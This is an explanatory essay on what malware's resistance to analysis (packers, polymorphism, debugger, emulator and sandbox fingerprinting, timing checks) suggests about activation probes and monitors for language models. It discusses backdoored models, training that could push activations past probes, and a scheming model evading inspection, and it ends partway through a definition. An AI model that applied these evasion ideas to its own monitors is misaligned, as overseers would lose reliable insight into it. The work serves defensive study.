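# What malware's resistance to analysis predicts for inspecting the internal states of AI models

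## What do malware analysts and people who inspect AI models each look at?

Malware analysts study harmful software to learn what a suspicious program does, how it works, and how to recognise it next time. For decades, malware authors have tried to prevent this by disguising their code and writing programs that check for analysis tools and hold back harmful behaviour while they are being analysed. Analysts have found ways around these defences, and most of this history is public.

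People have been inspecting AI models for much less time than they have been analyzing malware. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, computes many intermediate numbers to produce each word. Researchers can read some of those numbers for signs that a model is deceiving someone, or that a user wants help with an attack. These readings are of little use if the numbers can become misleading. Malware is the obvious place to look for experience with a subject that resists inspection, and *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) has already made the comparison for tests of AI agents.

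### Reading a program and running it

According to *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012), an antivirus analyst first decides whether a previously unseen file is a threat. If it is, the analyst looks for a signature, a pattern that matches the file and its variants but no legitimate program. Scanners on customers' computers then compare files against a database of signatures. This method can't detect a threat that no analyst has studied yet. It also depends on manual work, and several vendors have released signatures that matched legitimate files and so disabled the operating systems they were protecting.

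Writing a signature requires understanding the program, and one way to do that is static analysis, which means examining the code without running it. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a compiler turns into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor carries out. Some information is lost in the process, such as the size of data structures. Analysts rarely have the source code for malware, so they work from the binary. They can reconstruct the instructions and chart which parts of the program call which others. The main advantage of static analysis is that it can in principle cover every path through the program, including paths that almost never run. For example, if a program deletes files only when the date is later than 1 June, running it in May won't reveal the deletion, but an analyst who reads the code can find both the deletion and the condition that triggers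 it.

Code is harder to read when it depends on values that exist only at run time, and much harder when its author has disguised it. According to *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues, 2018), these disguises led analysts to turn to dynamic analysis, which means running a program under observation and recording what it does. Disguises matter less here because the program has to carry out its real instructions to do harm. A later survey, *Dynamic malware analysis in the modern era*, also rates dynamic analysis as the more robust approach, though it finds no single tool that covers every aspect of malware's behaviour.

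Much of what malware analysts record is system calls, the fixed set of requests a program can make to the operating system. An ordinary program needs these calls to open a file or send data over a network, so a log of them is a fairly complete account of what the program did to its surroundings. The exception is malware that has gained the operating system's own privileges, which can bypass the calls.

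A debugger gives a closer view by pausing a running program and letting the analyst step through it one instruction at a time. The analyst can also inspect or alter the program's memory and the processor's state. Programmers built debuggers to find faults in legitimate software and had no reason to conceal the tool. Afianian and colleagues point out that the mechanisms for pausing and stepping inevitably leave small changes in the system.

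Debugging also takes an expert's time. The security company McAfee received an average of 12,300 new samples a day in 2008, according to Egele and colleagues. By 2018 it was receiving more than 600,000 a day, according to Afianian and colleagues. Analysts can't step through that many programs, so vendors automated the work with sandboxes, which are isolated environments that run a suspicious program for a limited time and log what it does. Many sandboxes are virtual machines, in which a supervising layer of software gives the program an isolated duplicate of a real computer, while most instructions still run directly on the physical processor. An emulator imitates the processor and memory in software, which is slower but lets the analyst follow every instruction. Some analysts compare these sandboxes with bare-metal ones, which are ordinary physical computers without any detectable analysis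 component.

In a virtual machine or an emulator, the analyst can put the recording tools outside the computer that the program seems to be running on. This makes the analysis system more transparent, which in malware research means that it gives the observed program fewer signs of its presence. But from outside, the tools record raw memory and processor state, and the analyst has to infer from these values what is happening with files, programs and connections. Malware researchers call this problem the semantic gap, and people who look inside language models face a worse version of it.

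### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula. Training adjusts the formula's constants, called weights or parameters, in small steps to improve its outputs. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's, mixing in information from other tokens. From the final layer's output, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. This whole computation, from input to output, is called a forward pass. To write a paragraph, the model runs one forward pass per token, adding each new token to its input before the next pass.

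Activations are the numbers that the model's intermediate layers compute. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one request to the next, activations depend on the text that the model is processing. Very simple arithmetic on the activations can often detect a property of that text, such as whether it asks for help breaking into a computer.

A probe is a small classifier that does this arithmetic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran labelled prompts through Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash, saved the activations from a middle layer, and trained probes to tell requests for help with cyberattacks from harmless ones. Google now runs probes like these in its public service. Training a probe changes only the probe's own parameters and leaves the language model frozen, as in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage and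 deception. Its linear probes read six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, with separate weights for each.

A linear probe has one weight for every number in the activation vector. Write h for the activations, w for the probe's weights and b for a constant, the bias. Then

score = w·h + b

where w·h means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception probes, takes as its baseline this score passed through the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability:

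P = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of zero becomes 0.5, large positive scores approach 1, and large negative ones approach 0. If P is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the case.

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but three are enough to see the mechanism. Let h = (0.8, −0.2, 1.5), w = (1, 2, 0.5) and b = −0.5. The score is

(1 × 0.8) + (2 × −0.2) + (0.5 × 1.5) − 0.5 = 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.65

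and the sigmoid of 0.65 is about 0.66. A threshold of 0.5 flags this case and a threshold of 0.9 lets it through. If the second activation had been −0.6 instead of −0.2, the score would have been −0.15 and the probability about 0.46, below both thresholds. The probe has nothing else to go on.

Logistic regression, the usual method for learning the weights from examples, adjusts w and b until P is high on the examples labelled deceptive and low on those labelled honest. A cruder method that *Beyond Liars' Bench* also tests subtracts the average activation vector of the honest examples from that of the deceptive ones and uses the difference as w. Either way, the probe learns whatever separates the two groups. If the deceptive examples all happened to be long and the honest ones short, it might well learn length. A probe that does well has found something that goes along with deception in its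 training data, but the model may not use it in deceiving.

A probe that runs while a model is in use, and flags behaviour of concern, is an activation monitor.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Malware scanners and activation monitors make the same two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Both rates depend on the threshold, which is the score a case must reach to be flagged. When the threshold is raised, the false positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false negative rate rises or stays the same.

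The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks cases, without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the harmful prompt scores higher in eleven, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Yet with the threshold at 0.5, this detector flags one of the four harmless prompts and misses one of the three harmful ones.

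Even a small false positive rate matters because harmful cases are rare. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 are harmful, a monitor that catches 90 of them with a 1% false positive rate also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. AUROC reveals little about this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would be impractical to use. It also doesn't show what the detector is responding to. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work for the point that even an AUROC of 0.998 doesn't necessarily mean a detector has identified malicious content.

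### Who or what would be resisting

The person who writes a malware program also writes the evasion into it. A language model has at least four candidates for who or what could produce evasion, and they differ in what they know and what they can change.

The first is a user. The Gemini probes exist because some users want help with attacks and will reword a request until it gets through. Such a user chooses the text, which influences the activations, but ordinarily doesn't see the activations or the probe's score. The model here is more like a legitimate program that someone gives hostile input, and isn't resisting anything itself.

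Someone who tampers with the model before release is in a stronger position. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes adversaries who can alter some of the training data, those who can alter the parameters directly, and those who control only the inputs. The tamperer aims to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model must still perform normally on clean inputs, or somebody will notice. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) built a simple example to test auditing. They added poisoned texts to the training data of a small language model (190 million parameters) so that it would produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword came up. This is the closest thing to malware in AI models, because the tamperer plans both the trigger and its effect, although the tamperer supplies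 only examples and training produces the mechanism.

Training can also produce resistance that nobody planned. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor fires, training favours any change in the weights that makes the monitor fire less. That change might remove the bad behaviour, or it might keep the behaviour and shift the activations to where the probe's score is low. Either change lowers the penalty. Something similar happens without any penalty if a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one that the monitor flags least. Aonzo and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

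Finally, the model itself might pursue a goal that inspection threatens, and act so as to pass inspection. This candidate most resembles the popular picture of a scheming AI, and it requires the most of the model. To evade an activation monitor on purpose, the model would need some information about whether it is being monitored, a reason to evade the monitor, and enough control over its own activations to do so. Experiments are needed to determine whether current models have any of these.

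A malware author can study the analysts' published methods, test a program against their tools, and rewrite it when it fails. Egele and colleagues describe the result as an arms race, in which better analysis tools lead to new evasion. The malware record is therefore evidence of what people do when they plan against other people, and it should apply best to users and tamperers, who also plan. It is a weaker guide to training pressure, because optimisation has no foresight and cannot draw on published methods. It will not necessarily arrive at the tricks a programmer would choose, and it may find some that no programmer would think of.

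### Which tool corresponds to which

The comparison between neural networks and compiled programs predates the worry that models might evade inspection. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) sets out the comparison in a table. The network's parameters correspond to the program's binary, its architecture to the processor or virtual machine that runs the binary, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or a direction in the activations to a variable.

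| Object of study | Malware analyst | Model inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The stored object, not running | Static analysis of the binary | Reading the weights |
| Outward behaviour | Running a sample in a sandbox | Testing the model on chosen inputs |
| Internal state during a run | Debugger | Probe on the activations |
| Effect of changing the internal state | Debugger | Steering, which adds a vector to the activations |

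Reading weights is the weakest of these pairings in practice, because people can read machine code with effort but can hardly read weights at all. In 2026, Goworek and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text and did not let it run any code. One of the two models had been poisoned with the gibberish backdoor. GPT-6 Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison came in a later round of training, it succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. It never found the keyword or described what the backdoor did.

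The same researchers had one striking success, with a small network for the video game Breakout that Astra had written directly, weight by weight. Two models translated the network back into ordinary code, and the code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had designed that network as a program, with only 4% of its weights in use, whereas a trained network uses nearly all of them. When Astra was shown networks that had learned new games by training, it mostly recovered where things sit on the board, which the first layer reveals, and missed the rules. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a related weakness in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs of vehicles and animals, and renumbered its outputs. Claude still worked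 out from the weights which outputs belonged together, but it named them from memory, in the dataset's published order, and every class pair it interpreted was wrong.

Running a sample and testing a model are much more alike. Each shows only what happens under the conditions the tester thought to try. The file-deleting program looks harmless when it is run in May, and the poisoned model looks normal until somebody types the keyword. The model's tester has more possible conditions to try, since the trigger could be anything a user might write.

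Comparing a debugger to a probe needs more care, because a debugger exposes the program's whole state and lets the analyst decide what to look at next, while a probe gives one number for a question fixed in advance by its training examples. An activation monitor is more like an antivirus engine that runs a file in an emulator and compares the contents of its memory with known signatures. A debugger's mechanisms also leave marks on the system around the program, whereas a probe reads numbers that the forward pass has computed anyway and doesn't change them, although steering does.

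Olah notes that most bytes in a computer's memory hold one thing each, partly because that is convenient for programmers and hardware, and that this is a large part of why reverse engineering is possible. Many neurons in a model respond to several unrelated things, so the meaningful unit may be a direction that runs across many neurons, and the inspector has to find the directions before reading anything from them. This makes the semantic gap harder to cross than it is for a malware analyst reconstructing files and processes from raw memory, who already knows what a file is and how the operating system stores one. The malware analyst is also recovering something that a person wrote. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, points out that ordinary software had source code before it had a binary, while a trained network never had any.

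A developer inspecting its own model has much better access than a malware analyst. The analyst receives a file written by a stranger and has to get it to run as it would on a victim's machine. The developer holds the weights and usually the training data, can record every activation, and can repeat exactly the same forward pass any number of times.

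## How does malware hide its code, and how do analysts recover it?

Malware analysts seldom see a program's real code in the file they receive. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how this came about. The earliest file viruses copied themselves unchanged from program to program, so a scanner could detect every copy by searching for a single sequence of instructions. Virus writers responded by varying whatever scanners were matching at the time.

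### Encryption, polymorphism and metamorphism

Cascade, a virus from 1987, introduced encryption. An encrypted virus consists of a scrambled body and a short, unencrypted routine that decrypts the body in memory and starts it. Adding this disguise took the author little work beyond writing the routine. Most of these viruses use a new key for each infection, so the body looks different in every file, but the decryption routine stays the same. According to *A Brief History of PC Viruses*, this left scanners only the first couple of dozen bytes of Cascade to search. Nachenberg reports that this was usually enough, although a short signature is more likely to match an innocent program. Some scanners therefore confirmed a match by trying simple decryption methods on the rest of the file, which often worked because the encryption was weak.

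Polymorphic viruses also vary the decryption routine. A mutation engine writes a new routine for each infection, using different instructions that have the same effect, and the more complex engines can generate billions of billions of billions of them. No fixed signature covers them all, but the decrypted body is still identical in every copy. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) reports that writing such a virus took weeks or months and that the result often had too many bugs to spread, while a researcher might need only a few minutes or days to detect it. Even so, some of the scanners that Ször and Ferrie tested missed copies of Memorial, a much simpler virus with only 96 possible decryption routines.

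Metamorphic viruses rewrite their whole code in each generation, so they have no constant body. The early ones made small changes. Regswap, from 1998, changed only which registers (the processor's internal storage slots) each instruction used. Ghost shuffled its ten subroutines, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but each subroutine stayed intact, so a search string could still find it. Zperm scattered jumps and useless instructions through its code and replaced some instructions with equivalents, so no search string could find it in a file or in memory. Its essential instructions still ran in the same order, and a scanner had to follow that order to recognise the virus. Metamorphic viruses are also harder to write. Nachenberg points out that random changes would usually crash a program, so a metamorphic virus needs an engine that makes only changes that keep the program working.

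### Packers and protectors

A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a routine to restore it at run time. The result is built like an encrypted virus, but anyone can apply a packer to any program. Packers began as a way to make files smaller, according to Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues in *SoK: Deep Packer Inspection* (2015), and most malware now uses one. An analyst who opens a packed file sees the restoring routine and a random-looking block of data that contains the original program intact. Using a ready-made packer takes almost no effort, but many malware authors write their own because scanners recognise the well-known ones.

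Protectors combine packing with other defences, and some translate the program into a private instruction set. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the protected file then contains the translated program and an interpreter, which is software that reads the private instructions and carries them out. This is called code virtualisation, and is unrelated to the virtual machines used as sandboxes. The analyst has to work out what each private instruction means before reading the program. The program's effects are unchanged, but it runs more slowly because the interpreter executes several real instructions for each private one. Games companies buy protectors to prevent piracy, and malware authors use the same products.

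### Letting the program unpack itself

A processor can run only instructions from its own instruction set, so an encrypted or packed program has to restore at least part of its code before that code can run. Nachenberg concluded that a virus can't do anything if it never decrypts itself, so any virus that is a threat will reveal its body when it runs. The analyst doesn't have to break the encryption, because the virus's own routine undoes it.

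Antivirus companies built this into their scanners in the mid-1990s under the name generic decryption. The scanner runs a suspicious file in an emulator and periodically searches the parts of memory that have changed for known signatures. Deciding when to stop is difficult because most files are clean, and the scanner would never find a signature in them. Nachenberg estimated that five minutes per file would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but no user would wait that long. Stopping after 15 instructions would miss viruses that begin with useless instructions. Virus writers exploited the need to stop early, and by 2000 the virus Bistro could begin with a block of code that did nothing for millions of steps.

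Generic unpackers apply the same idea to packed programs. They detect when a program executes code it has just written to memory, which suggests that it has restored some hidden code. The unpacker then saves a copy of the memory, called a dump. Some tools follow every instruction in an emulator. OmniUnpack instead tracks whole pages of memory, which is fast enough for use alongside an antivirus scanner.

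The restored code may be another unpacking routine, so the tool also has to recognise when it has reached the real program. According to Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, most unpackers assumed that the whole program is in memory at some moment, that it is restored last, that the packer finishes before the program starts, and that both run in the same process. To find out how often real packers meet these assumptions, the researchers ran two collections of samples in an instrumented emulator. One held 685 samples made with 389 off-the-shelf packers. The other held 6,088 custom-packed malware samples that users had submitted to a public sandbox between 2007 and 2014. The researchers sorted the packers into six types by how hard it is to retrieve the original program.

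| Type | How the original program appears in memory | Off-the-shelf packers | Custom-packed malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine restores all of it, then starts it | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| II | Several routines run in sequence before it starts | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | As in type II, but the routines jump back and forth | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | All of it is present at some moment, but packer code keeps running alongside it | 12.6% | 13.8% |
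| V | Piece by piece, as each piece is needed | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| VI | One piece at a time, hidden again after it has run | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The whole program is in memory at some moment in types I to IV, which account for about 97% of the off-the-shelf samples and 99% of the custom ones. The code could therefore nearly always be captured, but finding it was less certain, because in about 10% of the off-the-shelf samples and 14% of the custom ones the original program was not in the last layer restored. A sample packed with ACProtect had up to 216 layers, with the original program in the second, so an unpacker that kept only the final layer would have saved the packer's own code instead.

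Types V and VI are designed to defeat dumping. The packer Armadillo, for example, can run the program in one process while another restores a page of code each time execution reaches it. The analyst has to join many dumps together, and any code that doesn't run during the analysis stays hidden. No generic unpacker proposed by 2015 could handle these types, yet malware authors hardly used them. The average complexity of custom packers showed no clear trend over the seven years. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues suggest that such packers take too much effort to develop and slow the program down, and that type III may already be enough to get past automated scanners.

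These percentages need some caution because the study left out code virtualisation, and the table omits the 1,641 of the initial 7,729 custom samples that never unpacked anything in the emulator. The tool also recorded type III by default when it couldn't separate the packer's code from the program's.

A simpler way to frustrate dumping is to corrupt the dump. Maffia and colleagues found that packers mainly do this by erasing the header, the part of the program in memory that describes its layout. Packers also tamper with the import table, which the program uses to find the operating system's functions. Without this table, an analyst who has recovered the instructions can't tell which functions they call, and the recovered program won't run. *Obfuscation-Resilient Executable Payload Extraction From Packed Malware* presents a tool that uses hardware support to rebuild the table, because earlier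 methods were easy to evade or recovered only some of the functions.

Code virtualisation is a more serious exception to the principle that code must be restored to run. The interpreter never writes the original instructions back to memory, so a memory dump can't contain them. In 2015, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues described the problem as still unsolved. A complex metamorphic virus also has no constant body to restore. The principle therefore applies only to encryption and packing, and only to the parts of the program that run. For virtualised and metamorphic code, analysts can still observe the program's effects. Whether a similar constraint applies to a model's activations is a separate question.

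### What reading the code cannot settle

Some research detectors of the 2000s analyzed what a piece of code did instead of matching its exact bytes, so swapping registers or inserting useless instructions made no difference. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda argued in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007) that a determined malware author could defeat even these detectors.

An opaque constant is a stretch of code that always produces the same number, although an analysis tool can't determine that number by reading the code. Programs use ordinary constants for values such as the destination of a jump or the address of stored data. If opaque constants replace them, the tool can't work out where execution goes next or which data the program uses.

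The strongest version of the opaque constant contains a 3SAT problem. A 3SAT formula is made up of three-term clauses such as (a or b or not c), and the problem is to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The obfuscator picks a formula that no assignment satisfies, so the formula is always false when the program evaluates it with random values at run time. To determine the exact result for every possible run, a static tool has to solve the 3SAT problem by establishing that no assignment works. 3SAT is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the formula.

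This result concerns the worst case, and the formulas that an obfuscator generates may be much easier to solve. It also concerns exact answers, whereas an analyst could run the fragment a few times, see false every time, and guess that it is always false. Moser and colleagues anticipated this guess and made the fragment's output depend on earlier parts of the program, so that the analyst would have to run or simulate the program from the beginning.

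They also tested the idea on three computer worms. After rewriting, two of four commercial scanners missed all three worms. The other two each caught two, because their signatures included data that the rewriting had not changed. A research detector that looked for programs copying their own file recognised all three original worms but missed every rewritten version. With the simpler kind of opaque constant, ordinary programs grew by 237% on average, and with large 3SAT formulas some grew thirtyfold. Processor-intensive programs took about 50% longer to run, but this hardly matters to attackers because their malware runs on other people's computers.

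Running the program gets past most of this obfuscation, because the program computes the value of each opaque constant as it runs. Moser and colleagues concluded that static analysis should be combined with dynamic analysis, and later tools did this. *LOOP* (2015), for example, detects opaque predicates, conditions that look as if they could go either way but always go the same way. It records one run, turns the conditions along the path into logical formulas, and uses a solver to check whether each could have come out differently. Because it starts from instructions that ran, opaque constants and most other obstacles to static analysis don't stop it.

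### Do classifiers judge the content or the packing?

Treating any disguise as suspicious is easier but unreliable, because honest companies also pack their software to protect trade secrets and prevent licence abuse. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) found that up to half of the harmless programs in one security vendor's data were packed, depending on the period. The paper examined what machine-learning classifiers learn from packed files when they use only static features, such as header fields, imported functions and short byte sequences. The danger is that a classifier may learn to detect packing instead of malice, just as a probe meant to detect deception may learn the length of its examples.

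The classifiers did learn from the packing. One trained on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs wrongly flagged 2.6% of new harmless programs that were unpacked and 23.4% of those that were packed. In a harsher test, the researchers used some packers only for harmless training files and the rest only for malicious ones. They then swapped the two groups of packers in the test files. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, far below chance, because the classifier was sorting files by packer.

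When harmless and malicious programs were packed with the same packers, the classifier did surprisingly well, with false positive and false negative rates of about 12% and 11%. Packers leave traces of the original file, such as parts of its headers and its list of imported functions. A classifier can use these traces to separate the two groups without any information about what a program does, but the traces don't always carry over to another packer. For six of nine packers, a classifier trained without files from that packer still worked fairly well. For the other three, it flagged 44%, 47% and 83% of harmless programs as malicious. A classifier trained on files the researchers packed themselves missed about 42% of packed malware from the wild.

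Aghakhani and colleagues then wrote a packer that encrypted the entire program. Accuracy was still 73%, but only because harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger, which affected the size and apparent randomness of the packed file. After they removed those two features and chose the rest from a balanced sample, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

Commercial products did no better. In February 2019 the researchers submitted thousands of packed files to six antivirus engines that relied on machine learning and static features. Depending on the engine and the packer, the engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless programs. For every combination of engine and packer, the rate for malicious programs was within two percentage points of the rate for harmless ones, so the verdict gave almost no information about whether a packed file was malicious. These false detections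 can also contaminate research, because many studies take their training labels from antivirus engines.

Judging a file by its packer can still work when only criminals use that packer. Virus Bulletin's *Exepacker blacklisting* (2007) describes a policy of blocking every packer that malware authors had written for their own use and never released, and reports that blocking these packers caused no false positives. The policy depended on experts who traced the origin of each new packer.

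Adding evidence from running the program helps somewhat. *MLxPack* (Sun, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2022) tested seven machine-learning methods on more than 107,000 packed and unpacked samples and found that combining static and dynamic features raised accuracy by about 2% to 3%. But dynamic features are informative only if the program behaves normally while the analyst is watching.

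## How does malware detect an analyst, and how do analysts avoid detection?

A malware author can defeat dynamic analysis with a program that behaves differently on an analyst's computer. The program first checks for signs of an analyst's tools or machines, a technique called environment fingerprinting. If it finds any, it usually exits or does something harmless.

*Command & Control Understanding, Denying and Detecting* (Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja, 2014) divides the checks malware uses to detect analysis into two classes. Some look for traces of a particular analysis tool, such as its files or running processes. Others exploit general differences between an ordinary computer and a virtual or emulated one. A check for a particular tool works only if the malware author knows what to look for, but this is often easy to learn. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) describes how an attacker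 can submit a decoy program to a public sandbox, where it collects identifying details and sends them back to the attacker. Security companies share samples with one another, so the decoy may also run in private sandboxes.

### Traces of a debugger

Windows keeps a record for every running program, with a field that shows whether a debugger is attached. Malware can read this field, which is one of the simplest checks in the survey by Afianian and colleagues, and an analyst can easily defeat the check by resetting the field to zero. Malware can also search for a known debugger by name, so analysts rename their tools. Another check is to look up which program started the malware, because the Windows desktop starts a program when a user double-clicks its icon, whereas an analyst often starts it from the debugger.

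Breakpoints are harder to hide. A breakpoint marks a place where the program should pause, and the debugger usually sets one by overwriting the first byte of an instruction in memory with a one-byte instruction that interrupts the program. The program can detect this change by scanning its own code for that byte, or by computing a checksum of the code and comparing it with the expected value. To stay hidden, the debugger has to keep a copy of the original byte and supply it whenever the program reads that location.

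Some checks detect a debugger from how the system behaves. In one, the program deliberately causes an exception (an error condition that the processor reports) and has a routine ready to handle it. Normally, the routine runs. If a debugger is attached, Windows passes the exception to the debugger instead, and the routine's failure to run reveals the debugger. To avoid this, the analyst can set the debugger to pass such exceptions back to the program.

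Each of these countermeasures deals with a single check that the analyst must already know about. Nobody had an undetectable sandbox at the time, so *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti, 2011) called the defence of sandboxes "mostly reactive". Some countermeasures also take much more work than others. To falsify information that comes from the core of the operating system, for example, the analyst has to modify that core. Analysts also cannot treat every program that checks for a debugger as malware, because legitimate developers use the same checks to protect their software.

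### Differences between virtual and physical machines

A virtual machine has to run ordinary software correctly and quickly, but its makers have little reason to make it look like a physical computer. *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, 2007) gives an example from VMware, where Adams worked. For simplicity, VMware's product always imitated the same 1990s Intel chipset, so a virtual machine could have two modern AMD processors and 8 GB of memory on an old Intel motherboard. Operating systems ran normally on this combination, but a program could detect the virtual machine by checking its hardware.

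Analysts can disguise the most obvious signs that malware looks for. *BareBox* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2011) reports that the developers of Anubis, a sandbox built on the emulator QEMU, randomised its hardware identifiers and kept fixing known errors in its imitation of the processor. More convincing imitation devices take a lot of work to write and maintain, and any mistake in one gives malware a new sign to look for.

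A program can also detect an emulator by running an instruction whose result differs even slightly from a real processor's, and checking that result. In 2009, Paleari, Martignoni and colleagues showed in *A fistful of red-pills* that a computer could find such differences automatically. Their system generated instructions, ran each one from the same starting state on a physical processor and on an emulator, and compared the results. It turned every difference into a small test program. To discard unreliable tests, it then ran the programs on six physical processors and several versions of each emulator.

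In about two hours and without human help, the system produced 20,728 reliable tests for QEMU and 2,973 for another emulator, Bochs. Many used the same instruction with different data, so the tests covered only 875 and 171 distinct instruction codes. But malware needs only one working test, while the emulator's developers have to fix every error. They could use the same list, and the method grew out of a tool for finding faults in emulators. Repairs can be slow, however. Dinaburg, Royal and colleagues (2008) found in *Ether* that a way of detecting QEMU published in late 2006 still worked on the latest stable version at the time.

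Dinaburg and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect such errors. Proving that an emulator matches a processor on every program amounts to deciding whether two Turing machines (idealised computers) are equivalent, and no procedure can do that in general. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but real processors still have too many possible states for anyone to check them all.

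### Laboratory computers and missing users

A sandbox can look suspicious to malware even if its analysis tools are perfectly hidden. Vendors run as many sandboxes as they can on each server, so each gets few resources. According to *Evasive Malware Tricks* (Kolbitsch, 2017), malware looks for a single processor core, a small disk or little memory, which are unusual on a modern personal computer. Vendors can give each sandbox more resources, but then fewer fit on a server. Treating these checks as evidence of malice also produces false alarms because, as Maffia and colleagues point out, ordinary programs count processors to decide how to divide their work and measure the screen to arrange their windows.

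Malware also checks for signs of a human user. Kolbitsch describes malware that counted recently opened documents and treated a low number as a sign that nobody used the machine. Other malware, hidden in a document, ran only when someone closed it. Early sandboxes only opened the file, so the malicious code never ran. Analysts respond by making the machine look used and by simulating a user's actions. BareCloud, for instance, gave its machines a browsing history, saved passwords and personal documents.

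Analysts' precautions can also reveal a sandbox. Sandbox operators often intercept network traffic to keep malware from harming other computers. Some answer every domain name lookup, even for names that don't exist, to keep the malware running and reveal more of its behaviour. Malware can exploit this by looking up a name it knows is unregistered. The lookup would fail on an ordinary network, so an answer suggests a sandbox.

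The analyst can also return false readings instead of changing the machine. An emulator handles every instruction, so it can report four processor cores when there is one, or change the result when malware compares the current username with a list of names that sandboxes use. However, the analyst has to recognise a request to falsify the result, and programs can often get the same information in more than one way. Kolbitsch notes that malware can request hardware details through a Windows management service, which runs as a separate process. A sandbox that watches only the malware's direct requests will let the true values through. Kolbitsch, who worked for a sandbox vendor, nevertheless called full emulation completely invisible to malware, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of tests for detecting emulators that Paleari and colleagues generated.

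### Timing checks and false clocks

Observing a program usually slows it down, and malware can use a timing check to look for the delay. The malware author measures how long an operation takes on an unobserved machine and builds a threshold into the program. The program reads a clock, performs the operation and reads the clock again. If the difference exceeds the threshold, something has probably interrupted the operation.

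Suppose a malware program times an operation that normally takes 100 processor cycles, and treats anything above 500 as a sign of observation. If the supervising layer of a virtual machine intercepts the operation and adds 1,900 cycles, the total of 2,000 exceeds the threshold. If an analyst is stepping through the program in a debugger, the delay may be several seconds. The malware author doesn't need to know which tool the analyst uses, but the check doesn't identify it.

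Making virtual machines faster would not remove all these differences, because some operations are already quicker in a virtual machine, as Garfinkel and colleagues point out. Reading a value from a hardware device might take a hundred cycles on a physical computer, but only one if the device is simulated and its value is already in the processor's fast memory. The time may also vary more between attempts in a virtual machine.

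Analysts answer with a false clock. In the notation of Dinaburg and colleagues, let Δ_E be the time an operation takes without the analysis system and Δ_A the time it takes with it. Whenever the program asks for the time, the system subtracts

Δ′ = Δ_A − Δ_E

so that the program sees Δ_E. In the example, the correction is 2,000 − 100 = 1,900 cycles. The calculation is easy when the analysis system has interrupted an operation that would otherwise have run straight through, because the system can time its own work and subtract that. It is much harder when the system has replaced a routine of the operating system with its own. The original routine never runs, so the system has no direct measurement of how long it would have taken.

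The false clock also has to agree with everything else the program could use to measure time. For example, a program can repeat two operations on separate processor cores, one that the supervising layer intercepts and one that it doesn't. If the second finishes far more often relative to the first than it would on a physical machine, the program has detected the interception. Sandboxes that shorten the pauses a program requests also have to advance the clock by exactly the time they skipped.

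Clocks outside the machine are the hardest to falsify. A program can get the time from another computer or use the arrival of network messages as a clock. Afianian and colleagues found no countermeasure to outside clocks and described the problem as open. An analyst can disconnect the network, but will then learn little about malware that gets its instructions from a remote server.

### Moving the observer outside the guest

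Many of the signs described so far exist because the analyst's tools share an operating system with the malware. Dinaburg and colleagues built Ether, an analysis system that instead works from the supervising layer of a virtual machine, outside the guest (the system in which the malware runs).

They began with a formal definition of transparency. Let P be a program, E an environment and A the same environment with an analysis system added. Let T(P, E) be the trace of P in E, meaning the ordered list of instructions that P executes. The analysis system is transparent if, for every program P,

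T(P, E) = T(P, A)

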